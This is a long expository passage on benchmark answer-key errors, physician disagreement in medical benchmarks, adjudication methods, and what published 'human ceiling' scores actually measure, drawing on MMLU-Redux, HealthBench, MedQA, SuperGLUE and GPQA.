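Wrong keys also occur in benchmarks that nobody filtered for difficulty. MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Students helped collect the questions from free online sources. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject and released the results as MMLU-Redux. More than 9% of the 5,700 questions had errors. After adjusting for the number of questions in each subject, Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions have errors.

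Error rates varied widely by subject. In virology, 57% of the questions had errors, and about a third had the wrong answer in the key. For one question, the answer marked correct was to send the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. More than 20% of the questions in college chemistry and logical fallacies had errors, as did more than 10% in several other subjects, including professional law and formal logic. The overall rate of 6.49% is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust a virology score.

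Many of the faults came from copying. In college chemistry, software had split some questions in the wrong place, so that the last line of the question became option A and the real option D disappeared. An econometrics question refers to "equation 16", which is nowhere in the question. Almost any careful reader could spot these faults. The professional law questions are harder to check because they assume American law without mentioning it, which a lawyer from another country would notice but an American lawyer might not.

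The agreement between annotators fits this distinction. Cohen's kappa for whether a question had any error was 0.95 for college chemistry and 1.0 for formal logic, but 0.67 for virology and 0.64 for human sexuality. There were 14 annotators for 57 subjects, so many questions probably did not go to an expert in their subject. The annotators compensated by finding the original source wherever they could, which catches copying errors effectively but does not reveal mistakes in the source.

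The corrections had a large effect on scores in the subjects with the most flawed questions. In virology, the ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on all the questions and between 86% and 93% on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues also emphasise changes in ranking, such as Llama 3.1 405B's rise from 16th place to first. These changes are weaker evidence, because the model had been only three questions behind the leader and the corrected ranking covers only ten models and about 43 questions.

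Software can help choose which questions to check, but it misses many errors. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) looked for suspicious patterns in the probabilities that models assign to each option. In 373 questions that MMLU-Redux also covers, experts had found nine faults, and the automatic signals detected between two and four of them. Undetected errors can spread because benchmark makers often copy questions and their keys from earlier benchmarks, as *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes.

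### Specialists checking claims in their own fields

Audits of this kind can't measure how many wrong answer keys the auditors miss, because nobody has a complete list of the errors. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by planting errors. They asked doctoral students to check claims in long research reports that AI systems had written in answer to the students' own questions. Each student had published at least one peer-reviewed first-author paper in the area and chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The students labelled each claim as supported, contradicted or inconclusive.

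About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. For most of these, Huang and colleagues took a real sentence from a report and introduced an error, such as reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The others were narrow claims, such as a single statistic, that the researchers had confirmed in the cited source. The students knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

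Working without AI help, the students got 60.8% of the 143 known-answer claims right. Because 120 of the claims contained planted errors, someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The students' lower score means that they accepted many false claims. They were right on 87 claims, and at most 23 of those could be true claims, so they caught between 64 and 87 of the 120 planted errors, or 53% to 73%. (They may have noticed a few more if they lost marks for confusing "contradicted" with "inconclusive".)

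This is probably a fair warning about expert validators, even though claims in a report differ from benchmark questions. The students were matched experts with a financial reason to be careful. But each report had 40 sampled claims, one difficult claim could take hours, and Huang and colleagues had noticed in their pilot that attention declined over long sessions. A validator who had a whole afternoon for one question might do much better.

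### Answer keys that can change

Huang and colleagues propose treating the answer key as a current best judgement that anyone can challenge with evidence. Their procedure, Audit-then-Score, starts from the experts' original labels. An AI agent checks the same claims and, wherever it disagrees with a label, submits its own verdict with reasons and sources. An expert compares the two cases and changes the label if the agent's case is stronger. The agent receives a score only after this review, based on the revised key.

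The students did this three times, with a better agent in each round. Their accuracy on the known-answer claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. The later rounds took less work because there were fewer disagreements to settle. All three rounds together used about a third of the experts' total time.

In the first of these rounds, the agent was right on 104 of the 143 claims and the students on 87. With the agent's help, the students ended up with 115 right, more than either had got alone. They accepted the agent's correction in 32 of the 40 cases where only the agent had been right, and kept their own answer in 19 of the 23 where only the student had been right. No student found the right answer on the 16 claims that both had got wrong.

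Those 16 claims support the serious objection that a key revised with AI help may favour AI. The expert reviews only claims on which the agent and the key disagree. If the expert accepts a challenge, the agent gains a mark, and if the expert rejects it, the agent's score stays the same. Nobody reviews the claims on which the agent and the key share a mistake, so the agent can never lose a mark through an audit.

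Suppose a key has 100 labels, of which 10 are wrong. An agent matches 78 of the 90 correct labels and two of the wrong ones, so it scores 80%. It has the right answer on the other eight wrong labels, so its true accuracy is 86%. If the agent challenges all 20 labels it disagrees with, a perfect auditor accepts those eight challenges and rejects the other 12, which raises the score to 88%. The revised key has only two wrong labels, but the agent's score has gone from 6 points too low to 2 points too high. If the auditor also wrongly accepts two of the 12 bad challenges, the score rises to 90%.

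The improvement on the known-answer claims is good evidence that the key became more accurate, since Huang and colleagues fixed those answers before any agent took part. This improvement does not rule out a bias towards AI on the remaining claims, which have no independently known answers. Huang and colleagues accept that repeated revisions could fit the key to the agents' style of reasoning, and they plan a new expert audit whenever revisions change more than 5% of the verdicts. Their own agent acted as challenger in the last two rounds and then scored 83.4% on the finished benchmark, compared with 69.1% for the best rival using the same underlying model. Helping to write the key may explain some of that lead, though the agent from the first round had also helped and scored only 68.8%.

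A benchmark maker could reduce the bias by sending auditors a random sample of the claims on which the AI and the key agree, and by hiding which of two competing arguments came from an AI. If the benchmark compares AI systems with people, the people need the same right to challenge the key. Otherwise, a doctor who correctly rejects a wrong answer in the key loses the mark, while an AI system that gives the same answer as the doctor can have the mark restored.

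## Disagreement among medical experts

Physicians often disagree about medical questions, so a benchmark maker who needs a single answer key has to decide how to handle disagreements. The best approach depends on whether one physician made a mistake, the question leaves out a fact that both need, or the question has no settled answer in medicine.

### Three sources of disagreement

Suppose a question describes a man with a chest infection and mentions near the end that he is allergic to penicillin. A hurried doctor chooses amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, while her colleague chooses doxycycline. She has made a slip that more time would probably have prevented, and in a discussion she would correct it as soon as her colleague mentioned the allergy. A panel of ten would outvote her, because few doctors would miss the same line. Voting works less well against a mistake that many doctors share,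 such as prescribing nitrofurantoin close to delivery.

Disagreement is harder to resolve when the question leaves out facts. For example, a parent asks whether to take a two-year-old with a temperature of 39°C to hospital. One doctor imagines a drowsy child who has stopped drinking and says yes, while another imagines a child who is still playing and says no. If 100 doctors answered, they might split 60 to 40, but the split would reflect only what they had imagined. Giving them more time would not help. Discussion can reveal that they pictured different children, but someone then has to add the missing fact to the question.

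Sometimes doctors have all the facts but medicine has no agreed answer. For example, a healthy man of 60 may ask whether to have a PSA test, a blood test that can detect prostate cancer early. Screening prevents a few deaths, but it also leads some men to have treatment for cancers that would never have harmed them, and the treatment can cause incontinence and impotence. Two doctors who accept the same figures may weigh these outcomes differently. Asking more doctors gives a better estimate of how opinion is divided, and discussion may persuade one doctor to give way, but neither makes one answer correct. The man's own priorities might settle what he should do, so it is not always clear whether a question is unsettled or is only missing a fact about the patient.

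### Physicians' judgements in HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, provides the largest body of evidence on these causes. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. The benchmark contains 5,000 health conversations, and the physicians wrote criteria for judging an AI system's replies. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and an AI model scores the replies.

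To check that marking, OpenAI also had physicians judge whether replies met 34 widely used criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, where a case is one reply paired with one criterion. Nearly all cases had exactly two judges.

The physicians agreed nearly 78% of the time, but they would have agreed about 65% of the time by chance, because they marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is just under 0.4.

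Physicians had separately tagged some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved, which makes it possible to compare two of the three sources:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing information more than doubled the odds that medical experts disagreed, while unsettled medical questions had no detectable effect. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that benchmark makers could reduce disagreement by filling gaps in their scenarios. That seems right, though the tags marking these factors account for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

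The result for unsettled medicine probably doesn't apply to questions with a single keyed answer. Disagreement across the tagged cases averages 19.2%, the same as for HealthBench's group of cases about expressing uncertainty, so the physicians were probably judging whether a reply expressed the right amount of doubt. Two doctors can agree that an AI system should present the PSA test as a close decision for the 60-year-old, but still disagree if they have to choose between "test" and "do not test".

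HealthBench cannot show how many disagreements were slips, because no physician judged the same case twice. Evidence from pathology suggests the number could be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. For biopsies with atypia, meaning abnormal cells that are not cancer, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If HealthBench's physicians were nearly as inconsistent, adding more judges to each case would remove much of the disagreement.

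Differences between individual physicians account for only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, so few were consistently strict or lenient. The criteria account for another 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas overstate how inconsistently physicians judge particular cases by attributing the remaining 81.8% to this inconsistency. Part of that remainder reflects real differences in quality between replies, which physicians often agreed on. Based on the overall rate of agreement, these shared judgements make up roughly a quarter of the remainder.

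### Rechecking a licensing-exam benchmark

MedQA is a widely used benchmark of questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, each with one keyed answer. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) describes how Google researchers had 18 primary care physicians in the United States recheck all 1,273 test questions. At least three physicians answered each question.

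Each physician answered first without seeing the key, choosing as many options as seemed right, and reported whether the question referred to something missing, such as a figure or a laboratory result. The physician then saw the keyed answer and could revise their own. The researchers repeatedly drew committees of three from the physicians' responses and, in the stricter version of the analysis, counted a fault only if the whole committee reported it:

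| Fault | Share of questions | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 3.8% | 48 |
| Wrong key | 2.9% | 37 |
| More than one correct answer | 0.7% | 9 |

Missing facts were again the most common problem. Only the nine or so questions with several correct answers might involve unsettled medicine, and some of those may just be carelessly worded. Licensing examinations are meant to test accepted knowledge, so they should contain few such questions, and the low number is weak evidence of how often medicine is unsettled in practice.

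The strict voting rule keeps all three figures low. Individual physicians disagreed with the committees at a rate that implies one physician working alone rejected the key on roughly 15% of questions, about five times as often as a whole committee did. When the researchers required only a majority, they discarded up to 20.9% of the questions.

The physicians' answers overlapped by only about 50% before they saw the key and by about 75% afterwards. Some presumably recognised an answer they had forgotten, as a family doctor might with a rare metabolic disease last studied in medical school. Others may have deferred to the key, especially as they spent only about four minutes on each question. Deference would make the 2.9% estimate of wrong keys too low. However, the questions came from many specialties, so three of the physicians could also have rejected the same correct key, which would make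 the estimate too high.

### When a wrong answer looks reasonable

Roy and colleagues' 44 medically educated participants examined 300 wrong answers by GPT-4 to questions from the same benchmark. Three participants read each explanation alongside the keyed answer. They could mark passages with any of seven types of error, call the response reasonable, or report a flaw that fitted no category.

At least two of the three participants chose the same label for 191 of the 300 explanations. Roy and colleagues report that about 29% of the answers in this group were labelled "reasonable", although all of them were wrong according to the answer key. Two participants also disputed the key's answers in their feedback.

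Some of these questions may have had two defensible answers. It is also possible that some explanations were convincing but wrong, since they averaged more than 250 words and a fluent argument could persuade a reader who has five minutes to judge it. When the researchers retested GPT-4 on the questions five months later, it chose the keyed answer on 27 of those for which its original explanation had seemed reasonable. This suggests at least some of the original explanations were persuasive but wrong, though a model might also switch between two defensible answers.

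Roy and colleagues did not compare labels by participants' nationality or training. They could hardly have compared countries reliably, because there were fewer than three participants per nationality on average and 26 of the 44 lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. The study is good evidence that medically educated people disagree about what is wrong with an answer, but it provides no evidence that country or training was the reason.

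### Why agreement rates are hard to compare

Three studies from 2026 report how much medical experts agreed on other tasks. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, physicians judged whether AI systems' written answers were correct. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, three clinical experts applied criteria to 108 AI responses about cancer patients. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, by Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, oncologists answered questions from the records of patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer.

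| Study | What the physicians did | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| German clinical questions | Judged whether an answer was correct | 80–89% | 0.56–0.66 |
| HealthBench | Judged whether a reply met a criterion | about 78% | just under 0.4 |
| Cancer care | Judged responses against criteria | 69–78% | – |
| Myeloma records | Answered from a patient's records | 65% | 0.57–0.69 |
| MedQA, before seeing the key | Chose from four options | about 50% | – |

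The kappas don't show that physicians agree more when they judge someone else's answer than when they produce their own, although the raw agreement figures are higher for judging. The myeloma specialists agreed on only 65% of their answers, yet their kappa is as high as that of the physicians who judged the German answers. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is much more likely when two people choose between "correct" and "incorrect" than when they each extract a treatment history from dozens of documents.

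Agreement also depends on the difficulty of the question. Among the myeloma specialists, kappa was 0.69 on questions that required a single record and 0.57 on those that required combining evidence from several dates and types of document.

### Specialty, country and date

When physicians judge cases outside their own field, apparent disagreement may reflect uncertainty. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared simulated patients in 41 scenarios. The gastroenterologist among them called the patients "comparable" in 22 scenarios, most of which did not involve digestive disease. The three physicians agreed much more on the other 19. Part of that increase is expected because removing every scenario on which someone declined to choose also removes many of the disagreements. Still, benchmark makers who let annotators answer "outside my field" can avoid recording uncertainty as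 disagreement.

Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians in HealthBench agreed more when they judged cases in their own specialty. But they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases assigned to them, which were usually a mixture of specialties, and they acknowledge that they could have missed a real effect. Matching physicians to cases by specialty is also difficult across countries. According to *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), the American boards define 24 specialties, German medical associations about 34 and the UK's National Health Service 84.

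The evidence on differences between countries is mostly about guidelines rather than measured disagreement between physicians. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of osteoporosis. American guidelines combine bone density with a risk tool that uses about ten variables, while German-speaking countries use a tool with about fifty variables besides bone density, sex and age. An American and a German specialist could therefore both follow local guidance and make different decisions about the same woman.

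Some benchmarks penalise such differences. Bui and colleagues describe a Spanish licensing examination that researchers translated into four languages while keeping the Spanish physicians' answers as the key. They also describe a chatbot for women in India that lost marks under HealthBench's criteria because its dietary advice did not match a list of fish from the American market.

When specialists disagree because their countries' guidelines differ, a benchmark maker can usually remove most of the conflict by naming the country in the question. The American and the German specialist would probably agree on what each guideline recommends. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*. They compared the American and international editions of *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians,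 and wrote 731 scenarios about points on which the editions differ, each with one set of marking criteria per edition.

The correct answer can also depend on the date. Bergamaschi and colleagues wrote another 630 scenarios, covering 140 topics, about American guidance that had changed between December 2025 and September 2026. A doctor who follows the new guidance may lose marks against an answer key from the previous year.

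Medical professionals disagree on whether a benchmark should allow for cultural differences. Bui and colleagues asked 170 of them in Germany, Spain and the United States whether an AI system should give the same medical answer in every language or adapt it to the culture. Opinion was divided, and the Americans leaned slightly towards adaptation while the Europeans did not.

### Adjudicating to one answer

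In adjudication, another expert reviews a disagreement and chooses one answer, or the original experts discuss it until they agree. The case for adjudication is that many disagreements aren't worth preserving. In Moll and colleagues' myeloma study, two oncologists independently answered each of 500 questions about patients and agreed on 326. A senior haematologist resolved another 143 and excluded the remaining 31. Of the 143 resolved disagreements, 56 were between equivalent answers, 52 made no clinical difference, and only 12 were clinically significant. Recording both answers when they differed only in wording would have made the benchmark harder to use without making it more accurate.

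Adjudication also gives the benchmark maker a key with one answer per question, so anyone can compute a percentage score, but the key can look more certain than it is. Moll and colleagues tested an AI system against their adjudicated key, and its answers fully or partly failed to match on 115 questions. The same haematologist reviewed these and judged that the key was wrong on 11 and that both answers were defensible on another 39. So the system lost marks on 50 of the 115 questions without making a clear mistake. A doctor taking the same test could lose marks in the same way.

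The adjudication procedure also affects how much disagreement is found. For *LiveClin* (2026), one physician labelled each question, a second inspected the result, and the two revised it until both were satisfied. The physicians settled 91.4% of 1,407 cases in the first round. That is far above the 65% agreement in the myeloma study, but *LiveClin*'s inspectors were checking an existing answer, while the oncologists in the myeloma study worked without seeing each other's answers.

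Some benchmark makers settle disagreements by rule. The physicians for *MedConsultBench* (2026) disagreed about which risk factors were essential to a diagnosis, such as smoking history for pneumonia. The developers leaned towards "essential" whenever a guideline explicitly listed the factor. Outsiders can check such a rule, and the result doesn't depend on which physician is most senior. But the rule makes the guideline the authority, and good doctors do not always follow guidelines. When nine primary care physicians wrote management plans for Bergamaschi and colleagues, only 50.5% of the plans fully met the criteria. Many of the others left out something important, but some may have been sensible departures from standard advice.

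### Keeping the distribution of answers

A benchmark maker could instead publish how the physicians divided, for example that seven of ten chose option A and three chose option B. Borgohain and Mariathas favour keeping this information because it distinguishes an AI system that agrees with a minority of physicians from one that gives an answer no physician would accept. On the PSA question, that distinction is more useful than marking one side wrong.

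Medical schools can score questions on which experts disagree by using a script concordance test. Students read about a patient, receive a new finding and judge how it changes the likelihood of a diagnosis. The usual scoring gives full credit for the expert panel's most popular answer and partial credit for the others, in proportion to how many panelists chose them. If seven panelists choose option A and three choose option B, A earns 1 point and B earns 3/7, or about 0.43. *ER-Reason* (2025), an emergency medicine benchmark, uses this type of question but not the usual scoring. Two emergency physicians annotate each step, a third adjudicates their disagreements, and the consensus becomes the reference.

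Estimating how physicians' opinions are distributed requires many physicians, and even ten give only a rough picture. If seven of ten choose option A, its true support in the profession could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. At the pace of the MedQA physicians, collecting ten answers to each of that benchmark's 1,273 test questions would take about 900 hours of physicians' time. Most of HealthBench uses two judges per case, so when they disagree, their answers cannot show which view is more common.

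Keeping every answer also keeps the careless mistakes. If three of the ten physicians overlook the penicillin allergy, amoxicillin earns 0.43 points, even though it could kill the patient. The score measures how closely someone's answers resemble the panel's, so a panel of German physicians might produce different scores from an American one.

A benchmark that needs a single answer key can resolve much of this disagreement by asking physicians to explain briefly whenever they disagree. Adjudicators can then correct mistakes and return questions with missing facts to their writers. When the medical question itself is unsettled, the key could accept either answer, or the writer could ask what a named guideline recommended in a particular year. Dropping unsettled questions would be simpler, but it would leave out many of the decisions for which patients most want a doctor's opinion.

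## What a human ceiling measures

A benchmark's makers can score people's answers against its answer key and publish the result as a "human ceiling", an "upper bound" or "expert-level performance". These labels cover at least four different quantities, which can differ by more than 20 points on the same questions. An AI system may therefore pass one and still fall well short of another.

### Four quantities under one name

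Suppose five statisticians each answer the same 100 yes/no questions.

| Quantity | How to get it | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Average expert | Take the mean of the five scores | How a similar statistician would do |
| Best expert | Take the highest of the five scores | What one person can achieve |
| Majority vote | Mark the answer that at least three of the five gave | What a group can achieve by pooling answers |
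| Key limit | Subtract the key error rate from 100% | What someone who is always right would score |

The average score is a human baseline rather than a ceiling, since some people usually score higher. The best score is closer to what most readers mean by "ceiling", but luck inflates it, as it did the 60% "ceiling" for the language-processing researchers who predicted experimental results. A benchmark maker can avoid this by picking the best expert on half of the questions and reporting that person's score on the other half.

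### When a vote helps

A majority vote can beat every member of the group. If each of five experts has a 65% chance of being right on every yes/no question, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is:

10 × 0.65³ × 0.35² + 5 × 0.65⁴ × 0.35 + 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.76

The vote scores about 76%, 11 points more than the average expert. With 25 such experts it would score about 94%.

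Real experts tend to miss the same questions, which reduces the gain from voting and can reverse it. Suppose the five are each right 95% of the time on half of the questions and 35% of the time on the other half, where most people in the field share a misconception. Their average is still 65%. Their majority vote is almost always right on the easier half but right only 24% of the time on the harder half, so it scores 62% overall, slightly below the average expert.

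OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) shows how much the benefit of voting varies between tests, using one AI model instead of a group of people. OpenAI had its o1 model answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer. On a mathematics competition for American high-school students, voting raised o1's score from 74.4% to 83.3%. On a set of hard science questions, it raised the score only from 77.3% to 78.0%, and it slightly lowered the score on the biology questions. When o1 got a science question wrong, it mostly gave the same wrong answer again. Sixty-four chemists would differ more than 64 answers from one model do, but chemists who learned from the same textbooks will also share some mistakes.

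### What wrong keys do to a score

Key errors lower the score of anyone who knows the subject. To see by how much, let a be an expert's true accuracy, e the key error rate and k the number of options. On the correctly keyed questions, a share 1 − e of the total, the expert gets the mark by being right. On the others, being right loses the mark. The expert gets it only by being wrong and choosing the same wrong option as the key, which happens with probability (1 − a)/(k − 1) if wrong answers are spread evenly:

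observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + e(1 − a)/(k − 1)

If 15% of the answer keys are wrong on a set of four-option questions, an expert who is right 90% of the time scores 77% (0.765 + 0.005), and an expert who is always right scores 85%.

| Wrong keys | True accuracy 100% | True accuracy 90% | True accuracy 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90% | 65% |
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 62% |
| 15% | 85% | 77% | 57% |
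| 30% | 70% | 64% | 49% |

Wrong keys lower the most accurate people's scores the most, which also shrinks the gaps between groups. When 15% of the keys are wrong, two groups that are truly 25 points apart will appear 20 points apart.

The formula assumes that every question has exactly one right answer among its options, so it doesn't cover questions with two defensible answers. It also assumes that the expert's mistakes are unrelated to the key's, but this hardly matters for a strong expert. If the expert in our example chose the key's wrong answer every time she erred on a wrongly keyed question, her score would rise only from 77% to 78%. The formula also assumes that she is equally accurate on correctly and wrongly keyed questions, and this matters more. Question writers probably make more mistakes on hard questions, where experts are also less accurate. If her accuracy is 60% on the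 wrongly keyed questions and about 95% on the rest, her overall accuracy is still 90%, but her score is 83%.

A benchmark maker can also run the formula backwards to estimate true accuracy from an observed score s:

a = (s − e/(k − 1)) / (1 − ek/(k − 1))

The result depends heavily on e, which is rarely known precisely. A score of 64% on four-option questions implies a true accuracy of 74% if 15% of the answer keys are wrong, and 89% if 29% are. Audits of Humanity's Last Exam have produced estimates of e that far apart.

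*Healthy LLMs?* (2025), which tests AI models on British public health guidance, deliberately left faulty questions in its human test. Five people who had not reviewed the questions answered 600 in total, including some that reviewers had judged invalid. Their scores are easier to compare with the models' scores because both faced the same faulty questions, but the human score understates what the five people knew.

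### Human scores for SQuAD and SuperGLUE

Many early claims that AI had overtaken people at understanding language came from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, and SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks. Neither tests specialist knowledge. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) excluded tasks that needed it from *SuperGLUE*, such as reading medical notes, and wanted questions that most college-educated English speakers could answer. But both benchmarks are well documented, and they show how differently human scores can be produced.

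Declerck and colleagues traced how the makers obtained these scores:

| Test | Share of test questions people answered | How the makers combined the answers | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word meanings (WiC) | 21% | Averaged the scores on four sets | Not stated |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 3% | Majority of five | $23.75 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 17% | Majority of five | $17 |
| Multi-sentence reading (MultiRC) | 100% | Majority of four | Not stated |
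| SQuAD 1.1 | 100% | Compared one person's answer with the others' | $9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 100% | Majority of about five | $10.50 |

Declerck and colleagues regard it as the most glaring problem that people answered only small subsets of the questions, while the AI systems had to answer the full tests. A random subset favours neither side, but it makes the human score imprecise. People scored 89% on 100 of the 3,245 yes/no questions, with a margin of error of about ±6 points. The best of the five leading systems in their comparison scored 92.4%, so its lead could easily be due to the choice of questions.

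The rules for combining answers probably matter more. Individuals averaged 80% on the word-meaning task. Five people with that accuracy would have scored 94% by majority vote if their errors were independent. For six of its ten tasks, SuperGLUE took a majority vote, and used only crowd workers who did at least as well as the median worker in a training round. The overall human score of 89.8% averages results from both methods, so it doesn't measure the performance of either a typical person or a group.

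SQuAD 1.1 used a stricter method, marking one person's answer against other people's. Someone could lose marks for a correct answer by selecting a slightly longer phrase than the others did, so Declerck and colleagues think the resulting human score is too low.

They also suspect that low pay reduced some scores. Crowd workers earned $3.60 an hour on a SuperGLUE task about news articles, where the best system in the comparison beat them by almost 5 points. This is plausible, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of pay. On MultiRC, where people scored 81.8%, errors in the answer key caused some of the lost marks. For a question about what changes an object's motion, the key lists "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false, so anyone who treats these as the same answer loses a mark.

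In a small experiment in Copenhagen, 25 people at a language-technology conference judged whether a word had the same meaning in both sentences of six pairs from the word-meaning task. According to the answer key, "fall" means the same in "fall asleep" and "she fell to pieces", but 17 of the 24 people who answered disagreed. The majority contradicted the key on three of the six pairs, so the group's vote scored 50%, no better than the individual average of about 52%. Six pairs are too few to estimate the key's error rate, and the organisers may have picked debatable ones.

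Declerck and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks provide no real evidence of superhuman ability, but add that nobody could use the same scores to show that people are still better.

### Four experts with nearly the same score

A narrow range of expert scores can look like a ceiling. *QuantEval* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested four experts in quantitative finance, the use of mathematical models in investing. The experts scored between 90.5% and 93.0% on 660 questions about financial knowledge and between 87.9% and 90.1% on 855 calculation problems. The paper calls these results an approximate upper bound, but its main comparison uses the averages, 91.75% and 89.05%, as the human scores, and on each part two of the four experts beat the average.

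The four experts' scores differ by about as much as luck alone would produce among people of equal skill, so their average is a fairly precise estimate for people like them, with backgrounds in quantitative research and trading. The experts finished in nearly the same order on both parts, so there may be small real differences between them.

However, the same scores are compatible with very different ceilings. A vote by three experts would score about 98% if they missed different knowledge questions, but about 92% if they all missed the same ones, perhaps because the answer key was wrong. Publishing each expert's answers, as Declerck and colleagues recommend, would show which case is closer to the truth.

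The four baseline participants may also have helped to build the dataset. The paper lists seven experts who took part in "dataset construction and evaluation" without separating the two jobs. Experts reviewed every question and could have it revised or rejected. If the baseline participants were among the reviewers, they had already seen questions they were later tested on and had helped to remove those they disagreed with. Sehwag and colleagues avoided this in SciPredict by recruiting separate experts for the human baseline.

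In QuantEval, the choice of human score affects whether a 2025 AI model beats that score on the knowledge questions, but not on the calculation problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering without writing out its reasoning, scored 90.8% on the knowledge questions, below the average expert but above the lowest-scoring one. On the calculation problems, the best model, GPT-5, scored 55.0%, far below all four experts.

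### Ceilings inferred from disagreement

Some researchers estimate a ceiling from how often annotators disagree, without testing anyone against an answer key. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) examines this approach using texts that people had labelled with emotions.

Suppose 70% of people would label a text "anger" and 30% would label it "disgust". A program that has to predict the label chosen by a random person does best by always answering "anger", and is still wrong 30% of the time. In general, the unavoidable error on a text is 1 minus the share of people who choose the most common label. Averaging this over all the texts gives the lowest error rate any program could achieve.

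Another route uses Fano's inequality, a result from information theory:

H ≤ h(ε) + ε × log₂(K − 1)

Here ε is the error rate and K is the number of possible labels. H is the entropy of people's labels, a measure in bits of how spread out they are, and h(ε) is the entropy of an event that happens with probability ε. The 70–30 split has an entropy of about 0.88 bits, so with seven possible labels the inequality holds only if the error rate is at least 13%. This bound is correct but much weaker than the exact figure of 30%, because many different splits have the same entropy. Inoshita therefore uses the exact calculation for the main ceiling and reports the Fano bound alongside it.

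Both methods require knowing the true split of opinion, but the main collection of texts in the study has only about 3.4 annotators per text. Three people drawn from a population split 70–30 will all agree 37% of the time, which makes the text look unambiguous. A researcher who treats the split in each sample as the true split would estimate an average unavoidable error of 21% instead of 30%, and would set the ceiling too high.

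Statisticians have developed corrections for this bias, but they give different results. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, Inoshita's estimates of the unavoidable error range from 26% to 39%, which puts the ceiling between 61% and 74%. Across the study's estimates, the unavoidable share of one program's errors ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%, so the program had either plenty of room to improve or none, depending on the method. After also allowing for careless labels and sampling error, Inoshita concludes only that at least about 33% of the program's errors were unavoidable.

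Inoshita also warns against using the agreement rate itself as an upper bound. In the 70–30 example, two random people agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A program that always answers "anger" matches a random person 70% of the time, and it matches the key every time if the key records the majority opinion of a large group. A model can therefore score above the agreement rate between annotators without doing anything remarkable.

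Emotion labels also differ from most specialised questions because the correct label depends on what people think. A chemistry question can have a right answer that 70% of chemists get wrong, and their disagreement does not limit the score of a chemist who knows it. On such questions, the method estimates how well anyone could predict experts' answers, rather than how often anyone could be right. It would be better suited to unsettled medical decisions such as PSA screening, provided the benchmark maker had asked many more than three doctors.

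### GPQA and questions that experts have already answered

GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions on which OpenAI tested o1, has several published expert scores. The full benchmark has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but developers usually report results on a 198-question subset called GPQA Diamond.

| Expert score | Who answered | Questions |
|---|---|---|
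| 65% | The benchmark's own expert validators | Full benchmark |
| Just under 70% | Experts with PhDs recruited by OpenAI | Diamond |
| About 81% | The benchmark's own expert validators | Diamond |

Sources often confuse expert scores on the full GPQA benchmark with those on its Diamond subset. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives 65% for the full benchmark, but *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025) and *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page of model results from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, both give that figure for Diamond. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation for a widely used set of testing programs, gives 65% at the top of the page and 69.7% further down. It credits the higher figure to the original GPQA paper, although the figure matches the score of OpenAI's experts, which was just under 70% according to press coverage reposted in Human Progress'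 *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*.

The validators' score rises from 65% to 81% because of how the makers chose the Diamond questions. According to Vals AI's results page, *GPQA Diamond*, the set contains questions that the expert validators answered correctly and that at most one of three non-experts did. This selection raises the validators' score by removing questions they got wrong. If the rule had been applied strictly, the validators would have scored 100%, so the makers must have made some exceptions.

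The rule also selects questions that really are easier for experts. In the voting example, experts are right 95% of the time on half of the questions and 35% of the time on the other half. If the benchmark maker keeps only the questions that two validators with the same skills both answer correctly, 88% of them come from the easier half. The validators score 100% on these questions, but a new expert with the same skills would score about 88%, compared with 65% on the original set. Of the 35-point rise in the validators' score, 23 points come from easier questions and 12 from luck.

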